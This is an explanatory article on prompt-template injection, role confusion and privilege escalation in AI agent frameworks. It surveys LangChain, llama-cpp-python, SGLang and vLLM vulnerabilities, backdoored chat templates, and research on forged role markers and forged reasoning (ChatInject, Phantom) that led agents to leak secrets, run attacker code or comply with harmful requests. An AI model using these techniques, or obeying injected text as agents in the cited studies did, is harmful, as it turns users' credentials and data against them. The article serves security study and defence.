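# Prompt-template injection and privilege escalation in AI agent frameworks

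## What is an agent's scaffolding, and what does it decide?

Prompt-template injection and privilege escalation are attacks on the software around an AI agent's language model. An agent consists of the model, which takes in and produces text, and ordinary code called scaffolding. The scaffolding builds the model's prompts, runs the tools the model calls, stores the agent's memory, passes work to other agents and checks permissions. Developers can build scaffolding with a framework, a reusable library or platform such as LangChain, Semantic Kernel or Langflow. The finished scaffolding of one product, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is called a harness.

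An agent's scaffolding is what opens files and sends emails, since a language model cannot do either by itself. The scaffolding also determines which text the model sees and how each piece is labeled. Most attacks in this field work by causing it to get one of those two choices wrong.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an office worker receives a report from a supplier and asks an agent to "summarise this file and email me the result." Even this harmless request passes through several points where a developer had to decide, usually long in advance, whose text to trust.

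The scaffolding starts by filling in a prompt template, a text with gaps. The fixed part might describe the assistant's job, and the gaps take the user's request, the date and the name of the file. Real products insert more text than this. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inserts before the user's first message: a description of file and network permissions (itself built from a template), optional instructions from a configuration file, "user instructions" collected from several sources, and a note of the current working directory. The collected instructions and the directory note both go in under the user's role, though the user typed neither into the conversation. So even in normal operation, the scaffolding attaches the "user" label, and the developer is trusting every source that fills a gap.

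At this point the application holds a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user, assistant or tool, but the model accepts only a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes). The chat template joins the messages into that sequence and marks each role with special tokens. An application's developer writes the prompt template, but the chat template belongs to the model, which learned that format in training. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the application, not the model, always sets a message's role.

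Formats also differ between providers. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface gives tool results their own message type, but Anthropic's puts them in specially marked blocks inside user messages. A framework that supports both has to keep track of the difference.

The model's first output is a request to read the file, consisting of a tool name and some arguments in a fixed format. Nothing has happened on the computer yet. The framework parses the request, matches it to a function, and decides whether to run that function and under what restrictions. Those restrictions can cover less than a user would expect. Codex has a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that it covers only Codex's own tool for running commands. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere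 must provide their own protection.

The harness may also ask the user for approval. Since people tire of approving things, some harnesses let a second model do it. He et al. describe this automatic permission review in Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code. The reviewing model reads a record of the conversation, allows actions that are low-risk or clearly requested, and blocks high-risk ones that the user didn't request. It relies on the text labeled as the user's to determine what the user asked for.

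Even with checks in place, a developer who runs a tool call is trusting the model's output, often too much. Ward, McNamara and colleagues (2024) concluded this in *Agent hijacking* after finding similar code flaws in several agent systems, including LangChain.

The framework then runs the file reader and appends the report's contents to the conversation as a tool message. It sends the whole thing back to the model, earlier messages included, and this loop repeats until the model stops asking for tools. The supplier's words now sit in the same sequence as the developer's instructions and the user's request, and only the role markers set them apart. (If the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that stands in for the original, so the software also affects what the model has left to go on.)

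If a report is long, the main agent might pass some chapters to a subagent, an agent that it starts for part of the task. The main agent's model writes a task description, and the harness starts a new conversation with it. The description needs a role, and the harnesses that He and colleagues studied present it as a user message, even though no human wrote it. If the main agent copied a few lines from the report into the description, the new conversation contains the supplier's text but no record of where it first came from.

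The last step is sending the email. When the user says "Email me", the code can take the recipient's address either from the user's account or from the arguments the model wrote. If the code uses the account address, even a corrupted summary reaches only the user. If the model fills in the address, the agent can send the report, or anything else it has read, to anyone.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types to the model, as when a customer tries to override a shop's chatbot. It is indirect when the text is in content the agent reads, as it would be if the supplier had hidden a line of instructions in the report. Ward and colleagues tried indirect injection on an agent much like the one in the example. They connected a LangChain agent to a Gmail account and had it summarise incoming mail. An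 email they wrote for the test led the agent to find a secret in another message and forward it to an outside address.

Marking the report as data doesn't guarantee that a model will treat it as data. Older kinds of software can enforce this distinction. In SQL injection, an attacker smuggles database commands into a website's form field, and programmers stop this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine will never interpret the field's contents as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models allow no such fix, because a model only ever predicts the next token from the text so far, with no separate channel for instructions. Role markers don't change this, because they are tokens in the sequence like any others. Training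 can give a model a strong tendency to respect them, but can't guarantee that it will.

This tendency is now quite strong, at least in OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model of that name, which the company trained to find prompt injections and then used in training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and scores above 97% on several older tests of indirect injection in developer tools and browsing.

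The 0.05% success rate doesn't settle the matter, for two reasons. First, GPT-5.6 trained against GPT-Red's own attacks, so the rate measures resistance to a familiar attacker. A new attacker can make a large difference. Against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in one set, where human testers had managed 13%. Second, attackers can try repeatedly. A rate of 0.05% is one success in 2,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 2,000 would be $1-(1-0.0005)^{2000}$, or about 63%. They aren't really independent, so this is only a rough guide. Still, the rate is too high if the model's resistance is the only protection for a mailbox, though it would be fine for a writing assistant.

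### The instruction hierarchy

The training that produces this resistance is based on a ranking of instruction sources. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which proposed the idea, compares a language model to an operating system. Operating systems reserve full control of the machine, known as kernel mode, for their own core code and give ordinary programs much less control. Language models at the time treated every instruction as if it had kernel-mode privileges. The paper proposed training models to defer to the more privileged instruction whenever two conflict. In the usual order, system messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool results.

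OpenAI's version has more levels. Root rules are at the top; they come only from the *Model Spec*, and no message can override them. Next come system messages from OpenAI, developer messages, user messages, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. Tool results and quoted text have no authority. The model should treat instructions in them as information unless somebody with authority has delegated some of it to them.

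That exception matters because users often delegate. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki page, which an intruder has altered. The user did give the page authority, but the assistant is supposed to notice that switching off two-factor authentication is an odd request from an IT department, and ask before acting. The ranking alone cannot give the right answer here, so the model has to use judgment.

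OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", though the new text adds a note that the model should not get round restrictions by delegating.

The *Model Spec* describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully match it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evaluations from 2024 and 2025 in which commercial models did not follow the instruction ranking, and describes how a model can give a user's request more weight than the system instruction it contradicts. Those evaluations predate GPT-5.6, so they probably understate how well current models follow the ranking.

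Privilege labels are coarse, and better training may not fix this. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that existing methods assign privilege using a few role labels that are fixed once training ends. An agent that reads a colleague's message, a public web page and the output of its own calculator may have one label, "tool", for all of them. The hierarchy also ranks labels rather than authors, so if the scaffolding puts the wrong label on a passage, even a model that applies the hierarchy perfectly will reach the wrong result.

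### Two kinds of privilege

"Privilege" has two meanings in this field, and attacks often move from one to the other. Instruction privilege is the authority a text has over the model because of its role. System privilege is what the agent's process and credentials allow it to do on computers and networks, which can be very broad. For example, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a browser agent that views pages, clicks and types inside the user's own browser, just as the user would.

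The supplier in the example starts with neither system privilege nor instruction privilege. The supplier has no account on the office worker's machine, and the report enters the conversation as a tool result, which has no authority. But suppose the report contains a hostile passage and the main agent copies it into a subagent's task description. The passage now carries the user's label, so the subagent treats it as a request from the user. If the subagent can also use the office worker's email account, the supplier can now direct that account through the passage. The supplier needed only to gain instruction privilege to make use of the user's system privilege, without stealing a password or breaking into anything.

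Text can also move in the other direction. An agent with permission to write files may write one that the harness later loads as instructions. He and colleagues found that text from a tool result can end up in a subagent's system prompt this way.

Security researchers call the underlying problem the confused deputy, in which a program with authority is induced to use it for someone who has none. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which gave the problem its name, describes a compiler at a timesharing company that had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the billing records, which the user could not have done directly. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own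 permission and the user's, and no way to specify which it was using. He adds that the code for writing the output was correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission. An agent that holds a user's credentials while it reads a stranger's file is in much the same position. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because nobody can fully remove the confusion.

### Attacks on the scaffolding

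An attack on the model succeeds because the model does something its developers trained it not to do. In an ordinary prompt injection, the model follows hostile text even though the text still carries its low-ranking label. An attack on the scaffolding can succeed even when the model behaves as trained. If a harness passes the supplier's text to a subagent under the user's label, the subagent's model receives it as a user message and correctly acts on it. More training in the instruction hierarchy would not help and might make things worse, since the model would follow the mislabelled text more reliably. The same is true of a framework that runs whatever the model writes as program code. Both flaws should be fixed in the software. Many attacks need both kinds of failure, such as an injection that gets the model to produce a certain output and unsafe code that acts on it.

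Flaws in the code can be listed in the same public catalogue as flaws in browsers and operating systems. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public identifier of one disclosed vulnerability; the LangChain flaw that Ward and colleagues reported is CVE-2024-21513. Many entries also have a severity score of up to 10 from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Vendors usually publish a score for the flaw in general, not for a particular installation. A framework flaw scored 9 may matter little if the agent runs in an empty sandbox, but a great deal if it has access to a company's email.

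## How can a prompt template be attacked as code?

A template engine, the program that fills in a prompt template, is a small interpreter. It reads the template, works out what each placeholder refers to, and carries out any instructions it finds. The simplest engines allow only a name in a placeholder. Others accept expressions that access parts of an object, and the most capable also support conditions, loops and function calls. Writing a template therefore means writing a program, usually a very short one, while filling in a placeholder only supplies data to that program.

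Suppose a shop's AI assistant opens each conversation with the template `Hello {user.name}`. The developer passes the template engine the whole customer record as `user` because that is easier than picking out the name, but the record also holds an internal credit rating. A customer who registers under a strange name can change only the greeting, since the engine copies the name into the text without interpreting it. But if the shop lets customers write their own greeting templates, one of them can replace `name` with `credit_rating`, and the engine will print a field the developer never meant to show. The engine is working as designed. The developer's mistake was to let customers write the template, which the engine interprets as code, when they only needed to supply a value.

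None of this involves the language model, since the engine finishes before the model receives the prompt. In template injection the attacker's text controls the engine, whereas in prompt injection it controls the model. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw, has a separate entry for each. CIRCL's *CWE-1336*, the entry for template engines, describes a product that lets outside input contain syntax the engine will interpret. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompts, describes a model that fails to distinguish user input from the developer's directives. A programmer can rule out template injection by keeping outside text out of the template, but David C argued that nobody can give a comparable guarantee for prompt injection.

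### Template injection on the web

Web developers encountered this flaw first because websites use template engines to build pages and emails. *Server-Side Template Injection* (Kettle, 2015) describes a marketing application that greets the recipients of a bulk email by name. The application is safe if it passes each name to a fixed template. But if it lets users edit the email and passes their version to the engine as the template, those users can run instructions on the company's server.

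Kettle found that this happens both on purpose and by accident. Wikis, blogs and marketing tools often let people edit templates as a feature. In other applications, a programmer pastes a user's text into the template before the engine reads it, instead of passing it in as a value. This mistake is easy to miss because ordinary input still produces ordinary output. It is also easy to make in an agent, because much of the scaffolding's work is joining pieces of text. If a developer joins a web page to the assistant's instructions and then runs the result through a template engine, the engine will treat any template code in the page as part of the program.

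Kettle demonstrated attacks on five popular template engines and achieved remote code execution (RCE) in two widely deployed business applications. RCE lets an attacker run code of their choice on someone else's machine. Some of the engines had a sandboxed mode meant to make untrusted templates safe, and Kettle escaped from sandboxes of this kind too. The documentation of FreeMarker, a Java engine, already advised developers to treat templates as part of their source code. Kettle agreed that responsibility lies with the application's developers, unless an engine's makers advertise it as suitable for templates from users.

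### CVE-2025-65106: LangChain's prompt templates

Ten years later, the same flaw appeared in LangChain. NVD's *CVE-2025-65106 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, dates from November 2025 and lists versions 0.3.79 and earlier, and 1.0.0 to 1.0.6, as affected. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1518* (2026) reproduces in full the maintainers' advisory, which explains the cause separately for each of the three template formats LangChain supports.

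The f-string format borrows its notation from Python. LangChain found the placeholders in a template with a standard Python function that returns everything inside each pair of braces, including any dots and square brackets. LangChain never checked that the result was a plain name. Python's formatter then evaluated the whole expression, so a template could access the attributes and elements of any object the application passed in.

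Mustache is a deliberately minimal template language, but LangChain's version could read the attributes of any Python object when a simpler lookup failed. The maintainers intended this as a convenience, so that a template could print the name stored in a user object, for example, but it also let templates read an object's internal properties.

Jinja2 is a much fuller language, with loops and conditions, and LangChain already ran it in Jinja2's built-in sandbox. The sandbox blocked attributes whose names begin and end with double underscores, which Python uses for its internals, but still allowed access to other attributes and methods.

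According to the advisory, templates could not call methods, so they could not directly tell an object to do something. But reading a secret doesn't require a call, because Python objects link to one another. An object links to its class, and a function links to the global variables of the code around it. Those variables can lead to the process's environment variables, where servers often keep passwords and API keys. Attribute access (the dot in `user.name`) follows a link, and indexing (the square brackets) picks one entry from a list or dictionary. Together, the two operations can be enough to get from an ordinary chat message to the server's secrets. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-65106* gives this as the reason for rating the flaw "Important" rather than "Moderate".

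The attack works only if the application accepts the template itself from an untrusted source, since someone who can only fill the gaps in a fixed template gains nothing. The application must also pass the template engine more than plain strings, which give an attacker little to find. The maintainers say most applications pass only plain strings, but LangChain applications often pass in chat message objects, which expose far more data, to insert earlier turns of a conversation.

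GitHub scored the flaw 8.3 on version 4.0 of the CVSS scale, and Red Hat gave it 8.2 on version 3.1. Red Hat calls the impact "systemic", while LangChain's maintainers write that most applications use fixed templates or none at all, and so are not vulnerable. These claims are largely compatible, because the scores describe what an attacker can do to a vulnerable application, and the maintainers are describing how many applications are vulnerable. Neither party published a count. The maintainers' view seems right for typical chatbots, but platforms that let customers design their own prompts have more reason for concern.

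### The fix, and two corrections to it

The maintainers released fixes in versions 0.3.80 and 1.0.7. An f-string placeholder may now hold only a plain variable name, and LangChain rejects anything else when the application creates the template. Mustache templates can access values inside dictionaries, lists and tuples, but not inside other Python objects. The maintainers also blocked all access to attributes and methods in Jinja2 templates. They considered only the f-string behaviour a clear vulnerability and described the other two changes as defensive hardening.

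The Jinja2 change broke existing templates, so the maintainers restored the old behaviour in version 1.1.3, reasoning that Jinja2 is only for templates from trusted sources anyway. They added a note to the advisory but left the original description of the fix above it. A developer who reads only that description could wrongly conclude that current versions block attribute access in Jinja2.

The f-string fix was also incomplete. In April 2026 the maintainers disclosed CVE-2026-40087, recorded in OSV's *GHSA-926x-3r5x-gfhw* (2026). Two of LangChain's template classes, one for dictionaries and one for images, had never applied the new check. The check also covered the variable name in each placeholder but not the formatting instructions that may follow it, where Python allows further placeholders. This second flaw was less serious because in simple cases it produced an error message instead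 of a leak. Versions 0.3.84 and 1.2.28 fix both flaws.

This follow-up flaw scores 5.3, compared with 8.3 for the earlier flaw, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the 5.3 uses an older version of the scale. The maintainers justify the lower severity by arguing that the two conditions for a serious leak rarely occur together. Applications that let users write templates tend to offer them only a few simple variables, and applications that handle rich internal objects tend to let only developers write templates. This is plausible, but the maintainers offer it as a judgement, not a measurement.

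### Prompt configurations that read files and run code

Applications often keep prompts in files so that people can edit and share them without changing the program. LangChain's older loading functions read a prompt's configuration, which can name other files, such as one that holds the template's text. NVD's *CVE-2026-34070 Detail* describes a path traversal flaw in these functions: they opened whatever path the configuration gave, without checking that it stayed inside the expected directory. An outsider who could influence the configuration could make the application read other files on the same machine.

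The functions restricted files only by extension, accepting text files as templates and JSON or YAML files as sets of examples. This excluded many files, but configuration files, which sometimes contain credentials, are often in JSON or YAML. The attack doesn't need a crafted expression or a flaw in a template engine, because the loader trusts the prompt's description before any engine runs.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026) dates the disclosure to 27 March 2026, and version 1.2.22 contains the fix. According to Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions*, the new version rejects absolute paths and paths that lead outside a directory, unless the developer sets the `allow_dangerous_paths` option. The maintainers have also deprecated the old functions and want users to move to LangChain's newer serialisation code, which has also had a serious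 flaw.

The package spacy-llm, from the company Explosion, adds language-model tasks to a text-processing library. Its prompt template sits in a configuration file, and the package rendered it with Jinja2 outside any sandbox. GCVE's *GHSA-793V-GXFP-9Q9H* (2025) records that in versions up to 0.7.2, an attacker who controlled the template field could run arbitrary code. According to Explosion's *Releases*, the attack required someone to load a pipeline from an untrusted configuration file. Explosion added the sandbox in version 0.7.3 in January 2025, about seven weeks before the public advisory.

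Catalogue entries can make a flaw like this easy to underrate. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj et al., 2026) uses the spacy-llm advisory as an example of what such entries leave out. The label "code injection" is correct, but it doesn't show that the hostile input arrives in a prompt template. A team that reviews its program code carefully but treats its prompts as mere wording could read the label and look in the wrong place.

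### Chat templates inside model files

Unlike a prompt template, a chat template comes with the model. People often download open-weight models as a single file in the GGUF format, which contains the weights and other information needed to run the model, including the chat template. The template is a Jinja2 program that the software runs every time it builds a prompt, so people who download a model to try it out may not realize that they are also running code from the file.

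In 2024 this led to a critical flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running such models. According to MITRE's *CVE-2024-34359*, the library read the chat template from the model file and rendered it with Jinja2 without a sandbox. A malicious model file could therefore run any code on the user's machine. The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw's severity as 9.7 and notes that a patch has long been available. The patch made the library render templates in a sandbox, but other projects had to learn separately to do the same.

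SGLang, a popular program for serving models to many users, still had the flaw two years later. CERT/CC, which coordinates many software disclosures, published CVE-2026-5760 in April 2026. When SGLang received a request to rank documents by relevance, it rendered chat templates from model files in an unsandboxed engine. Once an operator had downloaded and loaded a malicious model, a ranking request was enough to run the attacker's code on the server. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8. CERT/CC recommended the sandboxed version of the engine and reported that the maintainers had neither replied nor supplied a patch. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which suggests that a fix followed.

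vLLM, another serving program, had a milder problem that involved no model file at all. It allowed anyone who sent it a request to include a chat template of their own. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* describes the result: a template with excessive looping or recursion could use up the server's processor time and memory until the server stopped responding. Red Hat rated this moderate, partly because the attacker needed either an account or some other way to supply templates. According to GCVE's *GHSA-6fvq-23cw-5628*, it affected versions from 0.5.1 until the fix in 0.11.0.

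### What each fix leaves open

These projects restricted the template's syntax, ran the engine in a sandbox, or refused templates from outside. The best remedy depends on whether the attacker wants to reach the server's data, run code on the server, or change the prompt.

Restricting the syntax is the most reliable way to protect data while still accepting templates from users. If a gap can hold only a plain name, a template cannot reach into the object behind that name. The restriction also makes templates less convenient to write, which is why LangChain's Jinja2 restriction failed. The rule has to apply everywhere the framework fills in a template, and CVE-2026-40087 shows how easily developers can overlook one class. They can make such an oversight much less harmful by passing less data to the template engine. In the shop example, an engine that receives only the customer's name cannot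 print a credit rating, however badly the framework checks the template.

A sandbox suits applications whose templates need loops and conditions, as chat templates do. It would have stopped the reported code execution in llama-cpp-python, spacy-llm and SGLang, so leaving it out is hard to excuse. But sandboxes for rich languages have a long record of failures. GCVE lists a breakout from Jinja's own sandbox, CVE-2024-56326, in versions before 3.1.5. CIRCL lists a bypass of the sandbox for Twig, a PHP template engine, in the website software Grav as recently as December 2025. Researchers at GitHub Security Lab who concentrated on such bypasses compromised the underlying infrastructure of some systems they tested, which could have let them attack other customers. LangChain's maintainers advise against using Jinja2 for untrusted templates because, they say, it is difficult to sandbox fully. A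 sandbox that limits what a template can reach also doesn't necessarily limit how long it runs, which was the problem in vLLM.

A malicious template can alter the prompt even inside a perfect sandbox, because its job is to produce the prompt. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) modified the chat templates of eighteen models from seven families to add hidden instructions whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message. They left the weights unchanged and used only ordinary features of the template language that any working inference engine, the program that runs a model, has to support. When the phrase appeared, the models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without it, the researchers measured no loss in quality, so an ordinary trial of the model would reveal nothing wrong. The effect held across four inference engines.

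Fogel and colleagues then tried modified templates on agents in 3,868 test runs from two public benchmarks, and the hidden instructions got past every defence against prompt injection that the benchmarks offered. Those defences inspect input from users and tools, but the template placed the hostile text in the system part of the prompt, ahead of the developer's own instructions, so the model correctly gave it the highest priority. Models that followed instructions more faithfully were also easier to subvert this way, though the researchers say they did not establish that one causes the other. The sandbox removes the template author's system privilege but not their instruction privilege.

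Restricting the syntax has the same limit. A customer whose template contains only fixed text and plain variable names cannot read the server's memory, but still decides what text the model receives. If the framework sends the finished template as a system message, the customer's text carries the developer's authority. Besides checking template syntax, a platform that offers custom prompts has to decide which message role to give them.

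Refusing outside templates prevents these attacks, provided the software can identify which templates come from outside. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-61620*, the vLLM server now rejects any request that includes its own chat template, unless the operator has enabled a setting to trust such templates. Because a request could supply a template through more than one parameter, the check had to cover them all. Many applications could do without prompt templates entirely. LangChain's maintainers point out that a chatbot can often build its messages directly, which leaves no template to attack.

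vLLM's rule covers templates in requests, however, and not the one inside the model file. The operator chose that file, so the software treats its template as the operator's own. Yet the operator often got the file from a stranger. Fogel and colleagues explain that model developers usually release full-size weights, and that volunteers produce most of the smaller GGUF versions people actually run. Anyone along the way can replace the template. When the researchers uploaded their modified files to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, none of its automated scans flagged them. They reported this to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes an application for running models, and neither had committed to a fix when they published.

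Templates lack provenance, a record of where they first came from. An operator can supply part of it by comparing the template in a downloaded file with the one the model's original developer published, and Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. Checking the whole ecosystem may be more feasible than its size suggests, because the more than 1.8 million GGUF files they counted on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates. People could review that many, and a site could then warn about any file whose template was not on the reviewed list. However, new models would keep adding templates to review, and legitimate corrections to old templates would set off false alarms. Fogel and colleagues leave the question of whether auditing on that scale is practical to future work.

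## How can outside text pass for a message from the user?

A malicious chat template works only if somebody loads the attacker's model file. Ordinary outside text reaches the model more easily, because reading it is part of the agent's job. Suppose the supplier's report contains characters that look like the marker ending a tool result, followed by characters that look like the marker opening a user message, and then a request. The scaffolding correctly labels the whole report as a tool result, but in the token sequence the model reads, the report seems to end early and the request seems to come from the user.

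*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls this role confusion, where untrusted text gains a role's authority by imitating it. Here the harness labels the text correctly, unlike in the subagent example, but the model still attributes it to the wrong speaker.

Role confusion has two causes. The tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, may turn an imitation role marker into a real one. Or the model may judge who is speaking from how the text looks, even when every real marker is in place. Each cause needs its own fix, and some of the disagreement between studies comes from confusing the two.

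### Imitation markers that become real

A tokenizer gives each special token a reserved ID, which the model learns to treat as, for example, the start of a new message. Each special token also has a written form, so that people can write chat templates. If that written form appears in outside text, such as a supplier's report, the tokenizer should split it into several ordinary tokens. If it produces the reserved ID instead, the model receives a forged marker identical to a genuine one.

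Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that many implementations get this wrong. Hugging Face's widely used library had included an option to prevent it since August 2023. Willison thought the library's function for applying chat templates should also handle the problem, but wanted confirmation.

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited 256 chat tokenizers from among the most downloaded open-weight models. All 256 turned markers typed in a user's message into reserved IDs by default, and 99.6% also did so through the chat-template function. With the protective option switched on, 56.6% still let at least one marker through.

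The option fails because it covers only the tokens that a model's developer has declared special. Developers often leave out the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning, which agents depend on. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found this gap in 33 of the 67 distinct tokenizer configurations they examined. Of the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, 255 use one of those 33 configurations.

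### Models that go by appearances

A perfect tokenizer would not fix the second cause. To study it, Ye and colleagues measured which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the markers of five different roles in turn. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the roles apart. Since the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

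They then tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers in place, it gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the markers removed, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as the user's. The style of the text was producing the internal signal that the markers are supposed to produce. The same thing happened on four open-weight models. When the researchers relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output, the probe still gave them a 76–88% probability of being user text.

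The probe's readings also predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts in which they hid the same command, to upload a secret file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the words around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts where the command registered least strongly as user text, and in 70% of those where it registered most strongly. This is a correlation, and the surrounding words could also have affected the agent in ways the probe doesn't measure.

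The researchers found better evidence of causation when they forged the model's own reasoning instead of a user message. Six OpenAI models that refused almost all of a set of harmful requests complied with about 60% of them once the researchers added forged reasoning. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. But when another model reworded the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. That drop is hard to explain unless the forgeries worked mainly because of their style.

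Models apparently use both content and imitation markers to judge where text comes from, in proportions that vary by model. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested the two cues separately by asking models whether a given passage came from a tool. Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was more easily fooled by content. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that a model cannot distinguish sounding like a role from being one therefore seems too strong.

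It may seem odd that a model would use either cue when the special tokens give a reliable answer. The reason is that ordinary training doesn't penalise it for doing so. Edelman and colleagues show this with a small two-layer transformer that they construct by hand. To find out who is speaking, it looks back for a role word such as "user" or "tool", and gives each role word an attention bonus proportional to

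$$1 + s^{\text{real}} + \eta\, s^{\text{fake}}$$

Here $s^{\text{real}}$ is close to 1 if a genuine marker comes just before the word, and $s^{\text{fake}}$ is close to 1 if an imitation does. The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much imitations count. With $\eta = 0$ the model always identifies the true role, while with $\eta = 1$ it uses the role given by the most recent marker, whether genuine or imitation. Ordinary conversations contain no imitations, so $s^{\text{fake}}$ is always zero and $\eta$ has no effect on the output. Training on such conversations therefore does not favor the safe value, $\eta = 0$.

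### ChatInject and Phantom

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) hid instructions in tool results, either as plain text or wrapped in imitation chat markup, and compared the two on nine models. The markup raised the attack's average success rate from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agent tasks in settings such as banking and travel booking. The rate rose from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent, which checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading a tampered tool result.

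The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, forged markup raised the attack success rate from 0% to 57% for GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2 resisted because its own template barely marks roles, so the forged markup carried less authority. Markup copied from open models often worked even against closed models whose templates are secret, presumably because the formats are similar.

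*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) describes Phantom, a system that automatically searches for imitation markup that works well against a given model. Its success rate on AgentDojo averaged 79.76% across seven closed models from the GPT, Qwen and Gemini families, compared with 38.46% for ChatInject in the same test.

Deng and colleagues also assessed 942 commercial agents at a large technology company, and report over 70 vulnerabilities that vendors confirmed. In one case, they placed forged text in the comments on public web pages. When an agent on Alibaba Cloud went to summarise a page, it gave them full control of the cloud desktop it was using. The confirmations are good evidence that Phantom works outside benchmarks. One agent can have several flaws, however, so the count doesn't mean that 7% of commercial agents are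 vulnerable.

These attacks could exploit either cause. Deng and colleagues believed the tokenizer was unimportant. On the open model Qwen3-8B, they split the forged markers into single characters so that no reserved IDs remained, and the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that Phantom depends on text with the general form of a tag.

Zhan and colleagues dispute this. They gave models the same text under two encodings, with the forged markers either as reserved IDs or as ordinary tokens. A third version kept the reserved IDs but split some ordinary words into more tokens, to check that the longer token sequence didn't explain any difference. In InjecAgent's tests of directly harmful actions, Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the forged message 98% of the time with reserved IDs and 40% without. In three of the four model families tested, reserved IDs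 raised compliance by 39 to 66 percentage points.

On Qwen3-8B, the model Deng and colleagues had used, the difference was only 8 points. That model could often recognise the forged message from its text alone, apparently by reasoning, because the gap grew to 50 points when the researchers suppressed the reasoning step. Deng and colleagues had also picked cases in which the attack was already almost certain to succeed, which left their measure little room to fall. When Zhan and colleagues split the markers into single characters as Deng's team had, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 54 points less often. So the tokenizer matters a great deal on most of these models, but an attack can still succeed through the appearance of the text alone.

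### A test in which forgery mostly failed

In August 2026, He and colleagues got a very different result when they tried ChatInject's technique on six coding harnesses as a baseline for their own attack. They put the forged message in a software project's README file. It told the agent to run a script with one of 13 harmful objectives, such as stealing a password or deleting a database. The researchers allowed ten attempts per method and did not hide the malicious code.

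Forged chat markup achieved 3 of the 13 objectives in Gemini CLI and none in Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code, Kimi or OpenCode. The models often recognised the text as a prompt injection, and Kimi identified the markup as fake. A plain-language attack that presented the script as a required security check achieved 7 objectives in Gemini CLI and one each in Qwen Code and OpenCode. The forgery seems to have made the attack easier to spot in this setting. He et al. also tried forged reasoning. They write that every model rejected it, but their results list four successes in Gemini CLI.

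Improvements in the models are probably part of the explanation, but they can't be all of it. Phantom's targets included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while He and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which could often identify what was wrong with the text. But in October 2026 Edelman and colleagues fooled models of the newer generation, including Opus 4.8.

Edelman and colleagues tested whether models treat a forged user message like a real one. They ran each AgentDojo request twice, once from the real user and once as a forgery inside a tool result. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the requests when they came from the user and 29.7% when they were forged, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also obeyed the forgeries almost as often as they obeyed the user. Opus 4.8 obeyed the user more often, at 34.8%, but still carried out 22.0% of the forged requests. In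 a second set of tests, which used everyday requests such as calendar and email tasks, the forgeries succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they succeeded 72.5% of the time. The forged markers were encoded as ordinary text in all of these tests.

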